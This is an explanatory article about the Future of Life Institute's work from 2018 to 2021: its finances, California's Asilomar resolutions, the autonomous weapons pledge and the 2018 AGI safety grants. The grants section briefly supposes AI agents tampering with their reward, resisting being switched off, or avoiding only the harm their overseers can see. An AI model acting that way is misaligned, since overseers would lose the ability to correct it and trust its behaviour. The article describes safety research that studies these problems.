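# The Future of Life Institute from 2018 to mid-2021: weapons pledge, AGI safety grants, California's resolution, podcasts and awards

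## The institute after Asilomar, its money, and California's endorsement of its principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce existential risk, by which it means events that could cause human extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". These include nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but FLI is most concerned about artificial intelligence, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal or exceed human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. FLI worries that people will build AGI before they have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

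Five people founded FLI in 2014, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. They were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher who later joined DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark became president, and all five were still on the board a decade later.

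In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on AI safety. The *Finances* page on FLI's website describes the result as the world's first academic grant programme in the field. The first round funded 37 research teams in 2015, according to FLI's annual report *Making a Difference* (2018).

### The 23 principles

In January 2017 FLI brought together AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They produced 23 principles for developing AI, divided into three groups. The California Legislature later endorsed the principles in a resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which contains their full text.

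Five principles come under "Research Issues" and concern how the field conducts itself. Under the fifth, on avoiding races, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Thirteen more come under "Ethics and Values". Under number 8, an autonomous system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The last five, "Longer-Term Issues", are about systems that nobody had built in 2017. The most specific of these, number 22, calls for strict safety and control measures on any AI that can improve or copy itself in a way that might lead to rapid growth in quality or numbers.

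Nineteen of the 23 principles rely on the word "should" and only three on "must". None names a body that would check compliance, and number 22 requires strict control measures without specifying what would count as strict. That vagueness probably helped the principles spread. Research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI signed them, though they disagreed about how far AI would go or how soon. Number 19 openly accommodates that disagreement by starting from the absence of a consensus and concluding only that one should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI.

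### A small budget and a very large gift

The Future of Life Institute was tiny for an organisation with such signatories. In its annual report, it listed a core team of six and put its 2018 spending at $3 million. Three quarters went to research on beneficial AI, mostly to a new $2 million round of grants for AGI safety. Everything else, including its website, podcasts and work at the United Nations, cost less than $1 million, and it spent nothing on fundraising.

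The newsroom ProPublica collects the tax filings of US charities. Its *Future Of Life Institute* confirms the annual report, listing expenses of $2.99 million for 2018. FLI reported contributions of $2.1 million from all donors in 2015 and $10.4 million over the four years to 2018, so Musk's $10 million gift cannot have reached its accounts in one payment. The filings for 2018 to 2020 list no salaries for officers or anyone else, so presumably the core team worked as contractors or another body paid them.

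Open Philanthropy, a large funder that mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the institute a grant for general support in each of the three years. The table lists those grants beside the figures from the filings.

| Year | Contributions received | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Open Philanthropy grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.72 million | $2.99 million | $1.24 million | $250,000 |
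| 2019 | $2.38 million | $1.28 million | $2.35 million | $100,000 |
| 2020 | $0.48 million | $0.47 million | $2.36 million | $176,000 |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million | none listed |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million | none listed |

The institute spent about a sixth as much in 2020 as in 2018, when the grant round raised the total. Open Philanthropy's small grants therefore mattered more in 2020, when they were equal to about 37% of contributions, compared with 9% in 2018 and 4% in 2019.

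In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that had begun as a joke and soared in price that spring. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a conservative research group, values the gift at $665.8 million. That is consistent with FLI's filing for the year, which reported $670.5 million from all donors. FLI had spent $4.7 million in the previous three years combined, less than one percent of the gift.

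The public first heard a much smaller figure. In *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) announced a $25 million multi-year grant programme for reducing existential risk, made possible by Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". In the longer announcement on its website, FLI thanked Buterin twice but did not state the size of the donation. A reader could easily have taken $25 million for the size of the gift, but that amount was a little under 4% of what FLI received that year.

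The donation did not keep its book value. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets in 2021, as one would expect from an organisation selling a volatile token after its price had dropped. It still ended the year with $537.1 million, but a year later it had $11.6 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, which FLI filed with the lobby register of the German parliament, explains the drop: in 2022 FLI gave $372.7 million to other charitable organisations, almost fifteen times the whole programme it had announced, and lost another $150.8 million on its investments.

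FLI listed the $372.7 million as a single line, without naming recipients. According to InfluenceWatch, most of Buterin's donation became an endowment, a fund that an organisation keeps invested and draws on for its running costs. FLI says only that "part of" the gift serves that purpose. Either way, the endowment cannot be in FLI's own accounts. FLI had net assets of $5.1 million at the end of 2024, yet it spent $46.2 million in 2025 after what it calls limited fundraising, and covered the gap from funds "functioning as an endowment". My best guess is that much of the 2022 money went to sister organisations that hold it for FLI's purposes.

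 The filings point the same way: from 2023 on, they show Tegmark's pay as coming from a related organisation.

The announced programme went ahead. In the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) introduced its first recipients, eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. A panel of 25 academics had chosen them from almost 100 applicants.

### California adopts the principles

FLI had no prospect of that money in 2018, when it won the endorsement it was proudest of. It worked with Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, on a resolution supporting the Asilomar Principles, which Kiley hoped would get his colleagues talking. In *Kiley*, an interview with Nick-Kearney for the trade site Techwire, he said that earlier AI proposals in the Legislature had been narrow, but that he expected AI to disrupt nearly every area of policy. The third principle recommends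 exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers, and Kiley said he had used the resolution "as a way to begin that dialogue". At that stage its backers were FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies AI alignment.

The measure was Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, or ACR 215. A concurrent resolution expresses the view of both houses of a legislature. It is not binding, and in California the governor does not sign it.

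*23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan, records the resolution's path through the legislature. Kiley introduced it on 5 April 2018. On 30 April it went to the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which approved it 10–0 on 19 June. The full Assembly adopted it on 25 June, though LegiScan has no roll call for that day. In the Senate it went through the Rules Committee to the Judiciary Committee, which approved it 5–0 on 14 August, with two members not voting. The Senate adopted it 39–0 on 30 August, with one senator not voting, and the Secretary of State received it for filing on 7 September.

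Nobody fought over the resolution. LegiScan lists 73 sponsors: 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent. The recordings listed in *ACR 215* (2018), from the news organisation CalMatters, total about an hour across the two committees and both floors.

Most of the resolution is a preamble followed by the principles themselves. In the operative clause, the California Legislature "expresses its support for the 23 Asilomar AI Principles as guiding values" in developing AI and in making public policy about it. The one further clause contains the document's only instruction, which is for the Chief Clerk of the Assembly to send copies to the author.

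### What the endorsement was worth

In its annual report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrongly called ACR 215 a "new law" and offered it as a sign that its efforts were turning into legislation. The resolution created no duty for any developer or agency and no penalty for ignoring the principles. FLI knew this, because the day after the Senate vote it had conceded in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations", while calling the vote a historic show of support. The annual report also lists "39 CA reps" as supporting the principles, a figure that counts the senators but leaves out the Assembly.

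Kiley hoped, roughly, that the resolution would matter despite having no legal force because legislators would go back to it when they wrote laws. Five years later, in June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI a daily news story, the Republican assemblyman Josh Hoover introduced ACR 96, which would have expressed continued support for the same 23 principles. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), described it as "virtually identical" to ACR 215.

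That analysis, by Julie Salley, offers little evidence that the first resolution had any influence. Salley cited ACR 215 as a precedent and wrote that using the principles in policy decisions "could help to protect Californians", but she gave no example of a bill or decision that had drawn on it since 2018. She listed several pending AI bills without connecting any of them to the principles. She also wrote that the measure did not speak specifically to the existential threat that AI researchers and company heads had warned of that May, although principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation against "catastrophic or existential risks". Those risks were FLI's central concern, but they had evidently drawn little attention in Sacramento. No organisation, including FLI, had registered support for or opposition to ACR 96.

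The committee sent ACR 96 to the consent calendar, where the Assembly puts measures that nobody contests, and the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023, as Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August. Nobody had voted against the resolution at any point, but the official list of outcomes, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*, lists it as dead in the Judiciary Committee, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) marks it as failed.

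Legislators were still willing to make declarations about AI. In the same session they adopted SCR 17, which committed them to examine and implement a rival set of principles, the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". They were also writing binding rules, such as AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Neither chamber had anything to lose when the Assembly endorsed the Asilomar Principles 74 to 0 and the Senate let the endorsement lapse.

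California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). ACR 215 imposed no such requirements or protections, and ACR 96 would not have either.

### Advice on a law in the making

FLI next approached legislators more directly, organising an open letter to the European Commission in 2020 while the Commission was preparing binding rules for AI. The roughly 120 signatories backed meaningful regulation of AI in high-risk uses and urged the Commission to consider the capabilities of future systems as well as those already on the market.

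The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and FLI responded with a submission that summer. The draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose and placed the heaviest duties on those with risky purposes, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose systems fit badly into this scheme because customers can use them for many different ends, and FLI's main request was that legislators bring them within the Act. The Commission had also proposed to ban subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups where they cause physical or psychological harm to a person. FLI asked for the ban to cover any manipulative technique, and harm to society as well as to individuals.

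The EU's 2024 Act contains duties for providers of general-purpose models. Many others had also pushed for these duties by then, particularly after the release of ChatGPT, so FLI's influence is hard to measure. But at least the people addressed by a submission of this kind were drafting obligations, unlike Kiley and his 72 fellow sponsors.

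## The July 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

While ACR 215 was waiting for its vote in the California Senate, FLI asked AI researchers and companies to sign its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage human targets without human intervention.

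Whether a weapon falls under the pledge depends on whether a human or a machine makes the final decision to kill. In FLI's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn (2018) excluded the drones then in service, because humans controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a person. The pledge contains neither exclusion and does not define "support", so a firm that sold general-purpose image-recognition software to an army would have had to judge for itself whether it was keeping the pledge. Some signatories went further than the text required. The company Lucid, in a statement that Conn (2018) collected in *About the LAWS Pledge*, ruled out any use of its AI for weaponry.

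### From asking governments to making a promise

FLI had already hosted two open letters on these weapons. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, had helped create both. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It predicted that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them and they would eventually reach the black market. In an early count, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

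The second letter came from company founders, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. It addressed the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum where governments discuss autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) implored them "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but did not use the word "ban". The press release did ask for a ban, and Fortune (2017) pointed out the difference.

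Neither letter committed its signatories to anything. The pledge was the first time they had individually promised not to develop the technology, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), an item from a US Defense Department information centre. The pledge still called on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws", and signatories made their personal promise because these were lacking.

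The pledge gives a moral reason and a practical one. The moral reason is that we should not let machines make life-taking decisions "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". This objection would apply even if machines chose targets more accurately than soldiers do. But it assumes, without argument, that responsibility is lost when a commander hands the choice of target to a machine. A government could reply that it would hold whoever deployed the weapon responsible for every death.

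The pledge's practical objection is that autonomous weapons would be destabilizing. They would remove the risk and difficulty of killing people, and the chance of being identified as the killer, which would make them powerful tools of oppression, especially in combination with surveillance. A single group could also set off an arms race that the world has no institutions to manage. A voluntary pledge cannot prevent that directly, because one group is enough to start the race even if thousands of others abstain. It could help only indirectly, by making the weapons disreputable or moving governments towards a treaty. The pledge seems to allow for this, since it mentions "stigmatizing" the arms race as well as preventing it.

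Signatories do not have to report on their work, nobody is assigned to check it, and a signatory who breaks the pledge faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Most of them probably gave up nothing by signing. The 2015 letter said that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", and FLI's list of leading signatories contains no arms manufacturer.

### Stockholm and the signatures

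Max Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 in Stockholm, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which drew over 5,000 researchers a year. More than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed it. The signatories included Google DeepMind, University College London and the XPRIZE Foundation, as well as Musk, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, also signed as individuals, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*.

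Press coverage brought in more signatories. *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reported over 220 organisations and 2,800 people by 4 August. A European Parliament resolution in mid-September put the number of individuals at 3,089, and the annual report the following February listed 3,187 individuals and 244 organisations. Nearly all of the first year's growth therefore came within two months of the launch. The pledge is still open, and FLI's page now shows 5,218 signatures.

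### The KAIST boycott

Three months before Stockholm, FLI had helped with a campaign against the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university that was setting up a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Walsh organised a boycott by 56 researchers from 30 countries. They said they would end all collaboration with any part of KAIST until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*.

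KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, issued a statement almost at once, saying that the university had no intention of developing such weapons and would conduct no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". FLI published an account of the affair on 4 April (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The researchers had called off the boycott by 9 April (*Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, Times Higher Education, 2018).

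FLI wrote in its annual report that KAIST had "backtracked". Shin said there had been nothing to retreat from, since the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. Walsh accepted the answer but still had "a few question marks", according to Fortune (2018). The boycott may have stopped a weapons programme, or it may have got the university to put in writing a limit it already accepted. Either way, KAIST answered within days because the researchers could withhold something it wanted and had named a condition its president could meet with a letter, whereas the pledge put no one under similar pressure.

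### Geneva, Strasbourg and Pretoria

The pledge was more useful to FLI as a credential. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, responded to the pledge by inviting FLI to present at a side event during the CCW's August 2018 meeting. Ariel Conn of FLI's core team went, and also addressed the delegates on the floor. FLI published the speech as *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018). Most of it was the 2015 letter, read out almost in full. Conn added the closing lines of the 2017 letter, by then signed by 137 chief executives, and one sentence about the pledge.

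The meeting ended without conclusions. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) listed the 26 states that had endorsed a ban by then. The list included China but none of the other military powers at the front of AI development. That October, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) said that Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of them could block a treaty there.

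FLI had more success in Strasbourg, where on 12 September the European Parliament called for an EU common position on autonomous weapons and for negotiations on a binding ban. Its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The preamble mentions the 2015 and 2017 letters and the pledge, in clauses that Conn's *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (2018) quoted.

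The Future of Life Institute wrote in its annual report that these references came "as a result" of Conn's appearance in Geneva. That is possible, since the Parliament used signature counts from late summer, but the report gives no other evidence. Six political groups had tabled the resolution, and a majority that large probably did not depend on a citation. Like ACR 215, the resolution was not binding, and EU governments decide their own weapons policy.

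Also in August, Conn helped organise a two-day regional UN meeting in Pretoria, where 29 delegates from 20 African countries discussed autonomous weapons and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Two of the countries later signed the nuclear treaty. FLI reported no comparable step on autonomous weapons. In February 2019, Tegmark wrote that the UN effort to limit them had "collapsed".

### Slaughterbots and its critic

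FLI made its best-known argument for a ban in *Slaughterbots*, a short film it released in late 2017. The film shows palm-sized drones that recognise a face, fly to the person's head and fire an explosive charge. Terrorists obtain the drones and use them to commit mass killings. The film closes with an appeal from Russell. FLI estimated that it had 70 million views by the end of 2018.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the film misleading. He had led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomy in weapons. In his first article, which CNAS (2017) excerpted, he described the film as "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology was feasible. His objection was to four assumptions about people and governments, which Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, quotes in Mind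 Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018):

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large-scale coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable" to "completely fanciful". He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones. He also thought a ban could not keep crude versions from terrorists, since anyone can buy a hobby drone and adapt it.

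The film's plot requires all four assumptions, so Scharre needed to refute only one. The case for a ban requires fewer. The 2015 letter had also warned of dictators controlling their own populations and warlords carrying out ethnic cleansing. A government could turn micro-drones on its own citizens without terrorists stealing any, although that scenario still depends on mass production and weak defences.

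Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark wrote a point-by-point reply. Scharre closed the exchange in February 2018 with a piece that CNAS introduced in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He wrote that people who agree about what is technologically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. In comments for DSIAC, he predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, with greater autonomy and eventually in swarms, but he thought such groups were unlikely to be able to cause mass destruction.

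The film's assumption about defences looks more plausible now than it did in 2018. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology for a slaughterbot exists, citing fist-sized reconnaissance drones at the front and semi-autonomous weapons such as Russia's V2U. Choussat also discusses the limits of counter-drone technology. But a reconnaissance drone is still some way from a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists.

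### Would a ban do good?

After the 2017 letter, Kyle Bogosian, a writer on the EA Forum, published a post that named FLI and argued that nobody should spend effort on stopping these weapons. *On AI weapons* (kbog, 2019), a longer essay under Bogosian's username, concluded that there was no compelling reason to oppose them for the time being and that they might do more good than harm. It argued that critics dwell too much on accidents and moral dilemmas, and too little on who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power.

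Bogosian's conclusion depends on the premises that replacing soldiers with machines would save a substantial number of lives and would not make large wars much more likely. Aguirre disputed the second premise in a 2020 post for the Future of Life Institute, addressed to effective altruists who doubted that the issue mattered. He weighed the lives of soldiers against the risk of nuclear war.

Suppose that a conventional war would kill *N* soldiers and has a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear war, which would kill *M* people. Expected deaths are then *N* + *pM*. If machines do the fighting, the *N* deaths disappear but the probability becomes *q*, so expected deaths are *qM*. Using machines therefore increases expected deaths whenever *q* − *p* is greater than *N*/*M*. (Aguirre's post gives the difference in deaths as (*q* − *p*)(*M* − *N*), which is an algebra error, but his conclusion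 still holds.) Aguirre put *N* at tens of thousands at most and *M* at one to seven billion. With 50,000 soldiers and one billion victims, an increase of one in 20,000 in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit.

The argument therefore depends on whether autonomy raises that chance at all. Aguirre thinks it does, because armies want their weapons to be predictable to themselves and unpredictable to the enemy. When autonomous weapons fight each other, the need for unpredictability pushes designers towards flexible, fast-reacting systems, and a clash could escalate before any human could step in. Scharre shares some of this worry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he raised the possibility of a "flash war", by analogy with sudden crashes in automated stock trading. On the other hand, a government that has lost only machines in a border clash has no dead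 soldiers to avenge, and may find it easier to back down.

Aguirre's argument about escalation, even if correct, supports a different measure from the one FLI wanted. According to Aguirre, FLI wanted to ban lethal weapons aimed at people and was less concerned about those that attack vehicles or other machines. But the runaway clashes he describes are between machines, and many of those machines would stay in service under a ban on anti-personnel weapons.

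His argument about mass destruction fits the proposed ban better. Aguirre estimated that a slaughterbot could cost $100 in mass production. If half failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and a stock capable of killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. These are guesses about a weapon nobody had built, and they leave out defences, which were Scharre's main point. Such weapons alone also would not meet FLI's definition of an existential risk. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists conditions under which they would become a global catastrophic risk, including drones costing less than a dollar each and defences that lag behind, but concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

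The argument closest to FLI's main purpose was that governing autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI. Both involve rival states, secrecy and the temptation to cut corners on safety in a race. Aguirre wrote that agreement between military powers will not "arise from nowhere", and that these weapons are a good place to start because they are unpopular and few interest groups defend them.

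For this to work, the experience has to carry over from a class of weapons to a general technology with enormous civilian value, and the states have to succeed. Their success looks doubtful. Arms companies had good reason to become an interest group once the weapons proved useful, and a long public failure could teach governments that such agreements are hopeless. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, AI researchers who would have preferred that nobody develop "killer robots", consider a ban unachievable. They argue that the weapons states agree to ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently inhumane or ineffective. They favour limits on use and autonomy instead. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, advised donors to back research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures between the main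 powers, and to put less faith in multilateral talks.

### States and signatories since the pledge

The results of the talks partly support Ruhl's view. In December 2021 the CCW's members again failed to agree on a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021). That same year, a UN report on Libya's civil war suggested that autonomous weapons might already have killed people. In 2023 the members gave their expert group until 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be binding.

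Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it. The vote shows that governments widely share the concern, but the resolution did not prohibit anything.

DeepMind signed the pledge, but in February 2025 its parent company, Google, dropped its own commitment not to design or develop AI for use in weapons. Google had published that commitment on 7 June 2018, six weeks before the pledge's launch in Stockholm, as the news agency Pressenza noted at the time. Hassabis, who had signed the pledge both as an individual and as DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote Google's 2025 announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments who share their values should work together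 on national security.

This did not in itself break the pledge, which covers only weapons that kill without a human decision, whereas Google's old rule covered weapons in general. DeepMind could therefore help build a targeting system that leaves the final choice to an officer. But the pledge matters more now that Google's stricter rule is gone. If a customer later removed the officer from that system, DeepMind would have to judge for itself whether it had "supported" an autonomous weapon, and the pledge gives nobody else the right to ask.

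## The 2018 grants for AGI safety research

FLI opened its second grant round on 20 December 2017. The first round, in 2015, had funded AI safety research broadly, including studies of AI's economic effects and of human control over weapons. Other funders had since entered the field, but Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) argued that many focused on short-term issues. FLI therefore limited the new round to AGI. Applicants had to work on AGI directly or explain why their project was a necessary step towards making it safe.

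### The call for proposals

Applicants could come from any country and didn't need academic credentials, but they needed a university or other nonprofit to administer the money. They first sent a summary of 200 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. A panel invited some of them to write a full proposal of 5 to 15 pages, which anonymous outside experts reviewed. FLI expected to give each project between $50,000 and $400,000 over up to three years, and let universities keep at most 15% for overheads.

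FLI asked reviewers to rate proposals by their expected benefit per dollar, so a proposal that was unlikely to succeed could still win if success would matter enough. It ruled out research that aims to make AI more capable. It also warned against "fishing for money", meaning repackaging an existing research programme to fit the call. It wrote that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

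Some of the wording of the 2018 call suggests that FLI had learned from its 2015 grant round. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why the funder added $1,186,000 to that first round, reported that some applicants had not known which research was eligible or whether to negotiate the overhead cap with their universities. In the 2018 call, FLI suggested topics and offered to find another organisation to handle the money if a university refused the cap. FLI still pressed applicants to keep budgets tight, which Open Philanthropy thought might have driven some strong teams out of the first round.

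FLI planned to pay the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which the foundation makes grants on a donor's advice. That may be why Musk's gift never appeared in FLI's own accounts as a single payment.

### Ten awards from 181 applications

Conn (2018) announced the grant winners in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* on 25 July 2018, a week after the weapons pledge. All the money came from Musk's original gift.

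| Investigator | Institution | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Yale University | Research on how to govern advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | Mathematical theory of controlling an ideal general agent | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford University | Learning what different people want from robots | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Oxford University | Factored cognition as a route to safe AGI | $225,000 |
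| The Anh Han | Teesside University | Incentives to keep safety agreements during an AI race | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | University of Cambridge | How the generality of an AI system relates to its risks | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone | University of Texas | Teaching robots morality through feedback from teammates | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | Modelling how people cooperate without central planning | $150,000 |
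| Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | Learning goals from human behaviour when several agents interact | $100,000 |
| James Miller | Smith College | Handbook on utility functions for people who theorise about AGI | $78,289 |

The awards add up to $2,000,036. A total of about $1.78 million also circulates, most likely because somebody missed Hernández-Orallo's $220,000 grant, without which the sum is $1,780,036. FLI does not seem to have cut his award, because its *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023) still gives the original amount. FLI's current pages for Dafoe, Han, Hutter and Sadigh also match the 2018 list.

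According to the Future of Life Institute's annual report, 181 teams requested a total of $47 million. About one in 18 succeeded, and the average grant was $200,000, compared with an average request of $260,000. In 2015, 37 of nearly 300 applicants had won grants, or about one in eight. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reported that they shared about $7 million, an average of $189,000. Without the $1.5 million that went to one research centre for Oxford and Cambridge, the average was about $153,000, so FLI made larger grants to far fewer teams in 2018. It had set aside $4 million for work after the first round and spent half of it on the 2018 grants.

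FLI had said it expected to spend roughly 70% of the funding on computer science and related fields and 30% on economics, policy and similar fields. If the grants to Dafoe, Han and Miller are counted in the second group, the actual split was 71% to 29%.

### Small questions, ideal agents and unfamiliar teammates

Evans wanted to know whether people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones, an approach researchers call factored cognition. For example, if the question is whether a 400-page report supports its conclusion, one helper might check a table, another might compare a citation with its source, and a third might look for a contradiction between two paragraphs, but nobody would read the whole report.

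The idea matters for AI safety because of iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano. A person answers hard questions by giving smaller questions to several copies of the current AI model. This team is slow but more capable than the model alone. Developers then train a new model to reproduce the team's answers quickly, give the person copies of that model, and repeat. At every stage, the overseer should be more capable than the system it oversees. In 2015, FLI had given Christiano a grant for a similar, earlier idea, a system that acts as its operator would have chosen if consulted.

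AI models could not yet fill their role in Christiano's scheme in 2018, so Evans planned to use people instead, according to the abstracts in Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*. If people who each saw only a fragment of a task kept failing at it, the scheme would have a serious problem however good the models became. Success would be weaker evidence, showing that the reasoning can be divided up but not that a model trained on the answers would stay honest.

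Hutter's project was theoretical. His theory of Universal AI describes an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate and rules out those that conflict with what it has seen. It gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the program that generates them, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run such an agent, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it.

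The agent in this theory stands outside its world and interacts with it only through actions and observations. The theory therefore has trouble with the questions that safety researchers care about most, such as what an agent would do if it could tamper with its own reward or if someone tried to switch it off. Hutter proposed to extend the theory to agents that are part of the world they act in. He also noted that the theory covers only a single agent, that the agent does not explore safely, and that little is known about how to give it goals that match human values. Even a complete solution might not apply to neural networks, which have limited computing power and do not consider every possible world.

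Stone worked on robots that have to cooperate with teammates they have never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Researchers had studied this "ad hoc teamwork" as a problem of competence, and Stone wanted the robots to act morally too. He proposed a variant of TAMER, a method in which a person trains a machine by approving or disapproving of what it does. Human teammates would give negative feedback whenever the robot did something they thought wrong, until it developed what the abstract calls an "inner-conscience". But people can only punish what they notice, so a robot trained this way might learn to avoid only the harm that its teammates can see.

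### When unsafe development pays

Han, a computer scientist, studied why developers in a race might skip safety work and what could stop them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic model. Two teams compete for a prize *B* that takes *W* rounds of work. A safe team does one round at a time and pays for its precautions. An unsafe team avoids that cost and works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it has a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Each round also brings in a small income, which an unsafe team loses for that round if inspectors catch it.

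In the paper's main example, the prize is 10,000, safe teams take 100 rounds to finish and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast. The figures here leave out income and safety costs, which are so small beside the prize that they change the results by less than two points. Two safe teams tie, and each gets half the prize, worth 50 a round. Two unsafe teams also tie but finish in 67 rounds, so each half is worth 75 a round times 1 − *p*, the chance of avoiding disaster. An unsafe team with a safe rival takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round times the same chance, and its rival gets nothing.

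| Risk of disaster | Each team, both safe | Each team, both unsafe | Unsafe team, safe rival | Safe team, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

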